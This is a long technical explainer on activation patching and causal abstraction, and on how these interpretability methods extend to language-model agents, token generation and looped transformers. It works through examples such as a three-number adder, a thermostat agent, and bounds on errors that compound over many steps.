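# Causal abstraction and activation patching in AI systems that run in loops

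## Activation patching and causal abstraction on one forward pass

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Causal abstraction is the theory that sets a standard for such experiments by defining when a short, readable algorithm counts as a correct description of what a network computes. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow.

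Researchers developed activation patching and causal abstraction mostly on networks that take one input, compute once and stop. Many current AI systems write long chains of reasoning and read them back, or call software tools and respond to the results. Some reuse their own layers several times before answering. How much of the two methods carries over to systems whose outputs become part of their later inputs depends on the assumptions behind the methods in the simple case, a single forward pass.

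### A forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a language model, it computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts patch large models. The model splits the text into tokens (one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation, so a six-token prompt in a twelve-layer model has 72 activations, counting one per layer and position.

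Within each layer, a component called attention lets a position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the whole pass as a recursion in which a₀ = x and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for each layer l from 1 to L, with a_L as the output. Within a pass, later layers don't affect earlier ones. To get a second token, the surrounding software appends the first to the input and runs the model again.

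### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that gives the variable's value from the values of others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its formal definition with two variables. X is a digit, set to 0 by default, and Y is true if X is greater than 5, so Y is false by default. An intervention replaces a mechanism and leaves the others in place. Fixing X at 7 makes Y true, but fixing Y at true leaves X at 0, because X does not depend on Y. A solution of the model is an assignment of values that satisfies all the mechanisms at once. A model without cycles has exactly one solution, but the definition also allows models with cycles.

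A neural network is a causal model in which each activation is a variable and the arithmetic that produces it from the layer below is its mechanism. A researcher who signs as Erik points out, in an Alignment Forum comparison of ways to test interpretability hypotheses, that "acyclic deterministic causal model" and "static computational graph" are two names for the same object. Overwriting an activation partway through a pass is therefore an intervention in the strict sense, since it affects later layers without changing earlier ones.

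### Patching, step by step

What should the researcher write in? Zeros or random noise will often change the output, but they may do so simply by breaking something. Activation patching uses the value that the same activation took on another real input, which is why researchers also call it an interchange intervention. The standard procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out, takes three runs:

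1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", favours "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the stored one from the clean run. The later layers compute onward from there.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried at least part of what distinguishes the two prompts. To measure how far it moves, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

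recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. Recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer, position or attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) and plots the results to map where the relevant information is.

The map depends heavily on the choice of the second prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of patching into "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal the parts that process the landmark, while activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" reveal the parts that track the prompt's language and may not affect recall of the fact. How the prompt is corrupted also matters. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a peak two to five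 times higher when they added random noise to the landmark's tokens than when they swapped in another landmark. They recommend the swap because they suspect that noise pushes the network into states it would not normally enter.

Patching can also go in either direction. Restoring a clean activation inside a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can produce opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, the output requires both A and B, so corrupting A alone destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone has no effect on it.

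Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) generalized this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The noising score equals the denoising score plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the interaction is +1 in the "both" circuit and −1 in the "either" circuit. They proved that the term shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. On a grammar task whose prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, where the prompts were less similar. A patching score therefore describes a component's effect in a particular setting, and it is easiest to interpret when the clean and corrupted activations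 are close.

### A network that adds three numbers

Patching identifies a location that affects the output, but does not by itself show what the network computes there. To find that out, the researcher needs a hypothesis definite enough to predict the patched output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces this idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at some internal location, then adds c.

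The base input is (1, 2, 3), with the correct answer 6, and the source input for the patch is (4, 5, 6). In the hypothesised algorithm, we set S to its value on the source input, 4 + 5 = 9, and leave everything else at the base values, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activation at the location being tested, and run the network on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activation written in at that location. If the network also returns 12, the prediction was right for this pair. An output of 6 would mean that the patch changed nothing the output depends on. An output of 15 would suggest that the location already held the full total.

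One match is weak evidence, and this pair happens to show why. Each source number exceeds its counterpart in the base by exactly 3, so a location that held b + c would produce 12 too (1 + 11). A source input with uneven gaps, such as (4, 7, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the output uses | 6 | 6 |
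| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

For this reason Geiger and colleagues require the two outputs to agree on every pair of inputs, not just on a convenient one.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, to sum three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly, then tested each layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, adding the first two numbers and then the third described the model better than the other two orders, probably because attention can't use later tokens, so at the second number the model can add the first but not yet the third. Even so, this order matched the model only some of the time, although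 the model's answers were always correct. The middle layers seem to hold different quantities for different inputs, and the network changes gradually from one state to the next.

### The condition for causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simple high-level model predicts the effects of matching interventions on a detailed low-level model. Its central condition compares two routes. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the terms of the algorithm. Or the researcher can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes always end in the same place. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, slightly simplified:

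τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level algorithm. i is an intervention on L. Solve gives the values of all variables after the intervention, τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. In the adding example, i replaces an activation with the one saved from the input (4, 5, 6), and ω(i) sets S to 9. Both sides should then give S = 9 and a total of 12.

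The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers, so whether it holds depends on which interventions those are. The condition goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues, who asked in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) when a coarse model, such as one built on averages, can replace a fine-grained one. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern discuss a model of individual votes and a coarser model that has only the vote totals of groups. Forcing one voter's choice is a valid intervention on the first model, but it has no clear counterpart among interventions on the totals. The abstraction works only if such interventions are excluded. In neural networks, the allowed interventions are usually those that replace activations with ones from real inputs.

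The function τ, called the alignment map, translates low-level states, such as activations, into values of high-level variables. Geiger and colleagues assign each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a rule for turning their joint values into a value of the high-level variable. They leave out low-level variables that belong to no group. Hardly anyone writes such a rule by hand for a vector with hundreds of dimensions, so researchers use the inputs to define it. For example, the activation produced by (4, 5, 6) is mapped to 9 because the algorithm has S = 9 on that input. The resulting map covers only activations that some real input produces. It would also be inconsistent if two inputs gave the same activation but different values of S, in which case no alignment map would exist and the hypothesis would be false.

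The relevant quantity is often spread across many neurons, so the researcher may also have to search for the right group. A common technique, distributed alignment search, looks for a set of directions in the activation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, applies it by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the directions until patches along them reproduce the algorithm's outputs.

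Trained networks rarely agree exactly with an algorithm, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to test whether language models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. Patching the "carry" variable from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25, which has one, should turn 42 into 32. At the best layer, distributed alignment search reached only 65% accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, even though the benchmark leaves out sums that the model gets wrong. Accuracy reached 99% at the Llama model's best layer for the variable that holds the chosen answer in easy multiple-choice science questions.

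Erik explains that a score of 100% would still fall short of the full condition, because the score compares only final outputs, not intermediate variables. If a network and an algorithm always return the same constant, for example, any invented account of their inner workings would pass. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. One such assumption is that a patch does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant. Joshi and colleagues sensibly limit what can be concluded from an intervention. If changing an activation makes a model refuse a request, this shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. Further evidence is needed to show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for unfamiliar prompts.

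### What a single pass supplies

All of these experiments lean on properties that a single forward pass has anyway, so researchers rarely need to ask for them.

- The set of variables is fixed. Once the model has split the prompt into tokens, the number of layers and positions settles which activations will exist. A patch can change their values but cannot add or remove any.
- The computation is deterministic. The same weights and the same prompt give the same activations, so any difference between the corrupted run and the patched run comes from the patch. Chance enters only afterwards, if the software draws the next token at random from the probabilities. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory for this reason.
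- Every mechanism is open to the researcher, who can read and overwrite any activation exactly. Geiger and colleagues in 2021 described neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", which nobody could say of the weather or an economy.
- Positions match across the two runs. Copying an activation from the fifth token of one prompt to the fifth token of another makes sense only if the fifth token plays the same role in both. Zhang and Nanda swap in replacements with the same number of tokens, and the 2021 experiments padded sentences with an empty symbol to keep them lined up. This property is already the shakiest of the five. In multiple-choice questions the correct answer's position shifts with the length of the question, so Mueller and colleagues let the alignment choose its position afresh for each prompt.
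- There is an end point after which nothing reacts. Later layers do respond to a patch, and sometimes they partly undo it: Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. But that response is over when the last layer has run. The prompt is still the same, no new text has entered it, and no tool or person has seen the altered output and answered.

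## Three kinds of loop, and how unrolling removes the cycle

Current AI systems can run in three kinds of loop. In the token loop, the text a model generates becomes part of its context. In the action loop, the model's output changes an environment, such as a website or a folder of code, and the model then observes the result. In the layer loop, a network applies the same layers several times within one forward pass. One system can contain all three. For example, if an agent's model applied its layers four times per token and wrote 500 tokens before each action, each action would involve 2,000 rounds of the layer loop.

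### The token loop

At step t the software draws a token y_t from the probabilities that the model computes for the context c_t, and appends it:

y_t = f(c_t, r_t)
c_{t+1} = c_t + y_t

Here f contains a whole forward pass, r_t is the random draw, and the plus sign means appending. If c₀ is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and y₀ is "Paris", then c₁ is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and the model computes y₁ from c₁.

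Unrolling gives each variable a separate copy for every time step. The unrolled graph of the token loop contains a chain from context c₀ to token y₀ to c₁ to y₁ and so on. Each context also has an arrow to the next context, which keeps the old text, and each random draw has an arrow to its token. No arrow leads back to an earlier copy.

The same holds for the individual activations. They can be drawn with one column per token and the layers stacked from bottom to top. Arrows run upwards within a column and, through attention, rightwards to later columns. Generation adds an arrow from the top of the last column, through the chosen token, to the bottom of a new column. This creates no cycle, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the new token doesn't change the activations in earlier columns. The step looks like output feeding back into input only in a diagram of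 the network, which doesn't have a separate column for each token.

### The action loop

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and decides what stays in its context. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls this software a harness. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write the loop as follows:

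x_t = enc(o_t)
h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t)
a_t = π(h_t, x_t)
E_{t+1} = f_env(E_t, a_t)

The function enc turns the observation o_t, such as a web page, into tokens, and u adds them to the history h_t. The policy π, the model together with any reasoning it writes, picks an action a_t. The environment then moves from state E_t to E_{t+1}, which gives the next observation.

Unrolling the loop between an agent and its environment gives two parallel chains, one for the agent's history and one for the environment's state. At each step, an observation arrow runs from the environment's state to the agent's history, and an action arrow runs from the history to the environment's next state. When a coding agent edits a file and then runs the tests, the edit affects the environment through an action arrow, and the test results enter the history through an observation arrow.

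In the token loop, the next input is the old text plus the new token. In the action loop, a mechanism outside the network produces part of the next input. The environment can also carry an effect for many steps before the agent sees it. If the agent deletes a file at step 3 and first looks for it at step 9, the effect of the deletion passes through the environment's successive states until then.

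### The layer loop

Some language models save memory by storing fewer layers and using them repeatedly. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, give a general form for such models, here slightly condensed:

e = P(x₀)
z_{t+1} = R(W(z_t, e)), for t = 0, …, T − 1
output = C(z_T)

The vectors x₀ represent the input tokens. P and C are ordinary layers that each run once, P at the start and C at the end. R is the block of layers that the model reuses, and W mixes the fixed vectors e back into the changing state z_t. The index t now counts rounds inside one pass, and the model outputs no token between rounds.

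Huang and colleagues sort most existing designs into two families, named after the models Ouro and Huginn. In Ouro, P, W and C do nothing, so the model runs its whole stack T times, starting from the token vectors. Huginn has separate first and last layers, starts z₀ from random values and mixes in e at every round. In both families, the unrolled graph is a chain from z₀ to z_T, and Huginn's also has arrows from e to every round. The unrolled graph looks like an ordinary deep network in which many layers have identical weights.

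Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, did this unrolling in software. Their version of Ouro applies 48 layers four times. They number each application of a layer v = 48 · step + layer, counting both from 0, so layer 10 becomes virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154. This numbering matters because a standard tool for recording activations keeps one slot per physical layer, so each round overwrites the last and only the activation from the fourth round remains. The tool gives no error message, so a researcher could easily mistake that activation for the only one the layer produced.

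### The argument from acyclicity

Feedback seems to rule out patching and causal abstraction altogether. The argument would go like this:

1. Activation patching and causal abstraction require acyclic causal models.
2. Agents are cyclic, because their outputs become their inputs.
3. Therefore the methods do not apply to agents.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It accepts that existing techniques work on single components, but says that traditional methods assume "static, single-pass computations with linear causality", whereas agents involve feedback loops in which outputs become later inputs. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula et al., 2026) likewise describes mechanistic methods as limited to behaviour "at a single inference step". Both papers fairly describe how researchers have mostly used the methods, but that doesn't settle whether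 the methods require a single pass.

Besides the absence of dormant parallel pathways, Lin and Liu list two more unstated assumptions that are common in activation patching: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. They don't list acyclicity, but this is only weak evidence against premise 1, because single passes are already acyclic and a paper about them has no need to mention it. The definitions are a better test of that premise.

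### Cycles in the definitions

Causal abstraction's definition of a causal model allows cycles, so Premise 1 is false of it. Geiger and colleagues let a mechanism depend on every variable in the model, including the one it determines, and they turn an acyclic model of the bubble sort algorithm into a cyclic one.

Acyclicity guarantees a single solution. Without it, a model can have several solutions or none. Take the digit X and the truth value Y from the earlier two-variable model, and let each depend on the other, with X equal to 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5, the model has two solutions, (6, true) and (0, false). If Y is instead true exactly when X is at most 5, the model has no solution, because setting Y to true makes X 6, which makes Y false, and setting Y to false makes X 0, which makes Y true.

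The condition for causal abstraction still applies when there are two solutions or none, because it compares sets of solutions. Patching, however, needs exactly one solution for each input, because it copies a value from the solution for the source input. If there are two solutions, the definition does not specify which value to copy, and if there are none, there is no value to copy. Acyclic models have exactly one solution for each input, but so do some cyclic models. For example, if X is half of Y, and Y is X plus 1, the only solution is X = 1 and Y = 2.

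So premise 1 contains a grain of truth about patching. The argument then depends on whether agents are cyclic in the first place.

### Unrolling an agent

Whether the causal graph of a loop has a cycle depends on what its variables stand for. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a tool that searches the code of agents for loops that may never end. The tool draws a graph in which the call to the model is one node and the line that adds a message to the history is another, with special edges for jumps back to the start of a loop. This graph has to be cyclic to represent the loops, and each node stands for a piece of code, however often that code runs. But when the agent is running, the first and second calls to the model are separate events with different inputs, and the second cannot influence the first.

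*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the general reason that unrolling removes cycles. It describes a model that learns how the parts of a system affect one another, with a table recording which parts influence which. Two parts may influence each other, but causes always belong to time t and effects to time t + 1, so the unrolled graph is acyclic whatever the table contains. Even the model of X and Y is no longer contradictory if each variable is computed from the previous value of the other. Starting at (0, false), the pair goes to (0, true), (6, true), (6, false), and back to (0, false). The values never settle, but each starting point leads to exactly one sequence.

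Researchers who look for the causes of agent failures already describe agents this way. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as a causal model in time order, with a state, an action drawn from the model's probabilities, a tool's result, the next action, and so on to a score for the outcome. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a step may be a model call, a tool call, a retrieval, a branch, or a read or write to memory, and each step depends only on earlier steps and random noise. Treating the noise as an input turns every step into an ordinary function. Zhu and colleagues' example of feedback is also a chain that runs forward in time. An error in perception at step t restricts the reasoning at t + 2, then affects the choice of tool at t + 4, and causes a failure at t + 7.

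A constructed example small enough to work out by hand shows both views. A thermostat-like agent tries to keep a room at a goal temperature g. It reads the temperature o_t and responds with heating or cooling a_t, while sunlight adds a constant drift d at each step:

a_t = k(g − o_t)
o_{t+1} = o_t + a_t + d

Let k = 0.5, g = 20 and d = 1, and start at o₀ = 20.

| t | Reading o_t | Action a_t | Next reading o_{t+1} |
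|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 21 | −0.5 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 21.5 | −0.75 | 21.75 |

Without time indices, the action and the temperature depend on each other, which is a cycle. Indexing them by time gives seven variables for the three steps: o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and o₃. Each reading has an arrow to the action at the same step and to the next reading. Each action has an arrow to the next reading. The goal has an arrow to every action, and the drift has one to every reading after the first. All the arrows point forwards, so working through the variables in order gives one solution.

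Unrolling removes the cycle only if the time steps are short enough. Suppose an agent and a customer exchange ten emails a day. If the causal model has one variable per day for each of them, the two variables for a given day influence each other, so the model still has a cycle. Giving each email its own time step removes it.

A coarse description may still be more useful. "The agent keeps cooling because the room keeps getting warmer" combines all the actions into one variable and all the readings into another, which makes it cyclic. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstraction generally creates cycles in this way, even when the detailed model had none. The argument still fails, because both premises must be true of the same model. The step-by-step model has no cycle. Causal abstraction allows the cycle in the coarse model, and so does patching if each input has a single solution.

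### What the loops take away

Agents are still harder to study than single passes because their loops remove other things that a single pass supplies. The three kinds of loop differ a good deal in how many of these they remove.

| A single pass supplies | Token loop | Action loop | Layer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of variables | lost, since the text can vary in length | lost | kept if the number of rounds is set in advance |
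| Determinism | lost when tokens are random, but often recoverable | lost unless the environment also repeats exactly | kept, apart from a random start in some models |
| Mechanisms open to the researcher | kept | lost outside the model | kept |
| Matching positions across runs | lost once the texts differ | lost, often after one action | kept |
| An end point after which nothing reacts | lost | lost | kept at the end of the pass |

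The layer loop is the easiest to unroll. Ouro always runs four rounds, so its variables are as fixed as those of any other network. Huginn can run for a different number of rounds each time, but the researcher chooses the number, and can record the random starting state and reuse it. Because several virtual layers share the same weights, editing the weights changes all of those layers at once, while patching an activation changes only one.

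In the token loop, a patch can change which variables exist. If it makes the model write a longer answer, the patched run has columns of activations with no counterpart in the original. Even when both answers are the same length, the tenth token may be a number in one run and a comma in the other. Randomness is easier to deal with. Shah observed that a model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, reproduces its runs exactly. Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the software always pick the most likely token, because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic and on how many requests the server handles together.

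The action loop removes all five. A researcher can overwrite any activation in an open model but cannot do the same to the server behind a website, and often cannot return that server to an earlier state. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and demonstrates the method on mock tools with reproducible results. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the environments where an agent can do lasting damage.

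Aghzal and colleagues had trouble matching runs on live websites, where their agent, built on a small Qwen model, sometimes tried to use page elements that did not exist. Patching required pairs of runs that differed in one respect, with a valid action in one and an invented action in the other. They tried to make such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list of available ones, but the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs were no longer comparable. They conclude that no two steps of an agent share a comparable baseline. This is a good reason not to copy activations from step 3 to step 7, but a weaker objection to comparing two versions of the same step with the same history, as their own pairs did before the runs diverged.

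The loss of an end point changes what counts as the effect of a patch. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that play games against each other, warns that an altered action changes the history behind every later decision. A researcher who changes one logit without regenerating the rest of the game may miss the effect on the whole game. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* similarly notes that a single step with almost no direct effect on the outcome can have a large total effect, purely because it changed the decision made at a later step.

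The later steps can also shrink an effect. Suppose someone forces the thermostat agent's first action to −1 instead of 0 and then lets it carry on. The next three readings are 20, 21 and 21.5 instead of 21, 21.5 and 21.75. The difference shrinks from 1 degree to 0.5 and then to 0.25 because the agent reacts to the cooler room by cooling less. Both 1 degree and 0.25 degrees are correct measurements of the intervention's effect, the first after one step and the second after three.

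## Whether an abstraction that holds for one step holds for many

A high-level model of a loop starts each step from its own result at the previous step, so a small error can carry over and grow, which cannot happen in a model of one forward pass. A model that matches the system exactly over one step may or may not match it after fifty, depending on what the high-level state contains. If the one-step match is only approximate, the later match also depends on whether the loop shrinks or amplifies errors.

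### What a model of a loop must preserve

Let s_t be the complete low-level state at step t. For an agent, this consists of the text in the context, any activations that the software keeps for later steps, and the state of the environment. A function F turns s_t into s_{t+1}. The high-level model has a simpler state z_t and its own function G, and τ is the alignment map, as before. The high-level model must preserve:

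- the state at each step: z_t = τ(s_t)
- the transition to the next step: τ(F(s)) = G(τ(s))
- the effect of an intervention at any step: τ(i(s)) = ω(i)(τ(s)), where i changes the low-level state and ω(i) is the matching change to the high-level state

Random draws count as inputs shared by both models. The high-level model takes one step for each low-level step, instead of merging several steps into one variable.

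The thermostat agent has an exact model of this kind. At each step, the agent corrects half the difference from its goal of 20 degrees, and the sun adds 1 degree. This gives F(o) = 0.5o + 11. Let z be the number of degrees above the goal, so that τ(o) = o − 20 and G(z) = 0.5z + 1. If the reading is 21, the next reading is 21.5, which is 1.5 above the goal, and G(1) is also 1.5. Cooling the room by 2 degrees at any step corresponds to subtracting 2 from z.

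A coarser model fails if its only states are "warm" for readings above 20 and "not warm" otherwise. Readings of 16 and 20 are both "not warm", but the next readings are 19 and 21, so one room stays "not warm" and the other becomes "warm". No function G can map "not warm" to both. For G to exist, any two low-level states with the same high-level value must lead to next states that also share a high-level value. Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a similar requirement for neuroscience in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*. They treat cognitive states as abstractions of neuronal states that must be causally consistent in their dynamics as well as in the behaviour they produce.

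Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it does not check whether the agent reaches the predicted high-level state. In a loop, an agent could take the predicted action but end up in a different state, which would make the prediction for the next step unreliable. A one-step test therefore has to compare the next states too.

### When exact steps compose

If the transition equation holds for every state, it also holds over two steps:

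τ(F(F(s))) = G(τ(F(s))) = G(G(τ(s)))

The first equality applies the equation to the state F(s), and the second applies it to s. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps. The argument still holds if there is an intervention at step 7, because the intervention equation gives the right high-level state just after the change, and the transition equation applies to every step after that.

Theorists usually compose abstractions across several descriptions of one system, whereas the argument above links successive steps under one description. For example, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that exact transformations can be chained across levels of description, so an abstraction of a network carries over to a version of the network with its variables rewritten.

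For an agent, "every state" is a strong requirement. The high-level state has to contain everything that later steps use, including facts about the environment. Suppose the high-level action is "delete the file" and the high-level environment records only whether the file is in its folder. The agent can carry out this action by erasing the file or by moving it to the trash. Both lead to the same high-level state, but if the agent later tries to restore the file, it will succeed only if the file is in the trash. The abstraction therefore needs another environment variable that records whether the file is recoverable. A perfect model of the network alone would not help, because it cannot compute what the agent observes next.

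### A detail that stays in the transcript

The high-level state can also leave out something in the agent's own text. Suppose the high-level state is just the running total that a shopping agent keeps. The first two items cost 30 and 20 in run A, and 10 and 40 in run B.

| Instruction | Total in run A | Total in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the first item | 30 | 10 |
| Add the second item | 50 | 50 |
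| Add a third item for 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Remove the first item | 25 | 45 |

As long as the user only adds items, the total is a perfect high-level state for any number of steps. The abstraction fails at the last instruction, when the agent rereads the first price in the transcript and gets different answers in the two runs, even though both have a total of 55. A researcher who tested only additions would not have found this failure.

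Adding the first price to the high-level state fixes this case. If the user may remove any item, the state must include every price. If later steps might use anything in the text, the state must be the whole transcript, and the high-level model no longer simplifies anything.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) documents rereading in small transformers. The study trained transformers and recurrent networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then write the same number of response tokens. The obvious high-level model has a single count that goes up during reading and down during the response. It fitted the recurrent networks well on the main version of the task. These networks pass everything from one step to the next through a single vector. When the researchers replaced the latest hidden state in two-layer transformers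 with one from a different sequence, the output continued as if unchanged in 96.4% of trials. The transformers recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at every step, much as some tool-using agents recover information from the record of their own actions.

Grant and colleagues also proved that each attention layer can pass a running state on by only one update, so a two-layer transformer can't carry a count across twenty tokens. They note that writing out a chain of thought avoids this limit, because the model can write down its current state and read it back. The state is then in the transcript, where a patch to the latest activation may not affect it.

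A researcher can find such omissions by changing variables that the high-level model leaves out. In the shopping example, this would mean changing the first price while keeping the total the same, continuing the run, and checking whether any high-level variable departs from its predicted value. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built this kind of check into a metric called causal abstraction error, which averages the mismatch between the two models over sampled interventions, some of which overwrite the omitted variables with noise. They compared more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, some static and some changing over time, with known explanations. In six experiments with deliberately flawed explanations, interchange-intervention accuracy detected two of the flaws. The new metric detected all six,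 but only four without the check on omitted variables. That is good evidence for including the check, although none of the ten systems was a language-model agent.

### When each step is slightly wrong

Pîslar and colleagues explain that measuring an approximate match involves choosing how to score the similarity of two states, which interventions to sample, and how to combine the scores. If the high-level state is a number or a vector, so that two states have a distance between them, a simple bound shows how one-step errors can build up in a loop.

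Let e be the largest error that the high-level model makes in one step from a correct starting state. Let L be the amplification, meaning that one step of G multiplies the distance between two high-level states by at most L. The gap D_t between the translated low-level state and the high-level state starts at 0. At each step the old gap grows by a factor of at most L, and the new error adds at most e:

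D_{t+1} ≤ L·D_t + e

After one, two and three steps the gap is therefore at most e, e(1 + L) and e(1 + L + L²). Summing the series for T steps gives:

D_T ≤ e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

At L = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the sum is just eT. With e = 0.02, the bound is:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2,756 |

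The bound never exceeds e/(1 − L) when L is below 1, however long the run, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps when L is above 1. A one-step error of 0.02 could therefore be harmless or make the abstraction unusable over a long run, and a researcher also has to estimate L to know which.

The thermostat agent halves every difference, so L is 0.5 and the bound never exceeds 0.04 degrees. If the sun's effect is 1.02 degrees in the high-level model instead of 1, the actual gap approaches 0.04 degrees. But the bound can be far too high. If the agent responds with 2.1 times the difference from its goal instead of half, each step multiplies a gap by −1.1, so L is 1.1 and the bound after 50 steps is 23 degrees. The actual gap is only about 1.1 degrees, because the gap changes sign at every step and the errors largely cancel.

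The bound is loose when errors cancel in this way or when a run rarely visits the states where e and L are largest. It is also useless once it exceeds the variable's range, as a bound of 23 would for a high-level variable that runs from 0 to 1.

In other cases the bound is too optimistic because its assumptions are false. The error must stay below e at every state the run reaches, including states reached only because of an intervention. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), abstraction error is always relative to a chosen set of environments and interventions. If a patched run reaches states outside the set on which the researcher measured e, the bound no longer applies. G must also account for the environment's response. An average error can replace the worst case only if the researcher averages over the states that runs reach at each step. The result then limits the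 average gap, not the gap in any one run.

Many high-level states are labels, such as "searching" or "writing", which are either right or wrong. If a model predicts the label correctly at 98% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation is inversely proportional to its error rate. If errors are independent and occur at 1 step in 100, a researcher needs about 300 random one-step tests for a 95% chance of seeing one, yet about 39% of 50-step runs will contain at least one.

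### Testing recovered states against a known process

Nobody knows a language model's true high-level states, so it is hard to tell whether a researcher has recovered them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a later revision replaced its design and main results.

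In the revised version, the process has four hidden states and six symbols. From the first state, for example, it has a 0.7 probability of staying put, 0.2 of moving to the second state and 0.1 of moving to the third. The transition probabilities are the same in all three conditions, but the symbols reveal the hidden state clearly in the "easy" condition, less clearly in "medium" and barely at all in "hard". Abdullah X trained five two-layer transformers per condition until they predicted the next symbol almost as well as the best possible predictor.

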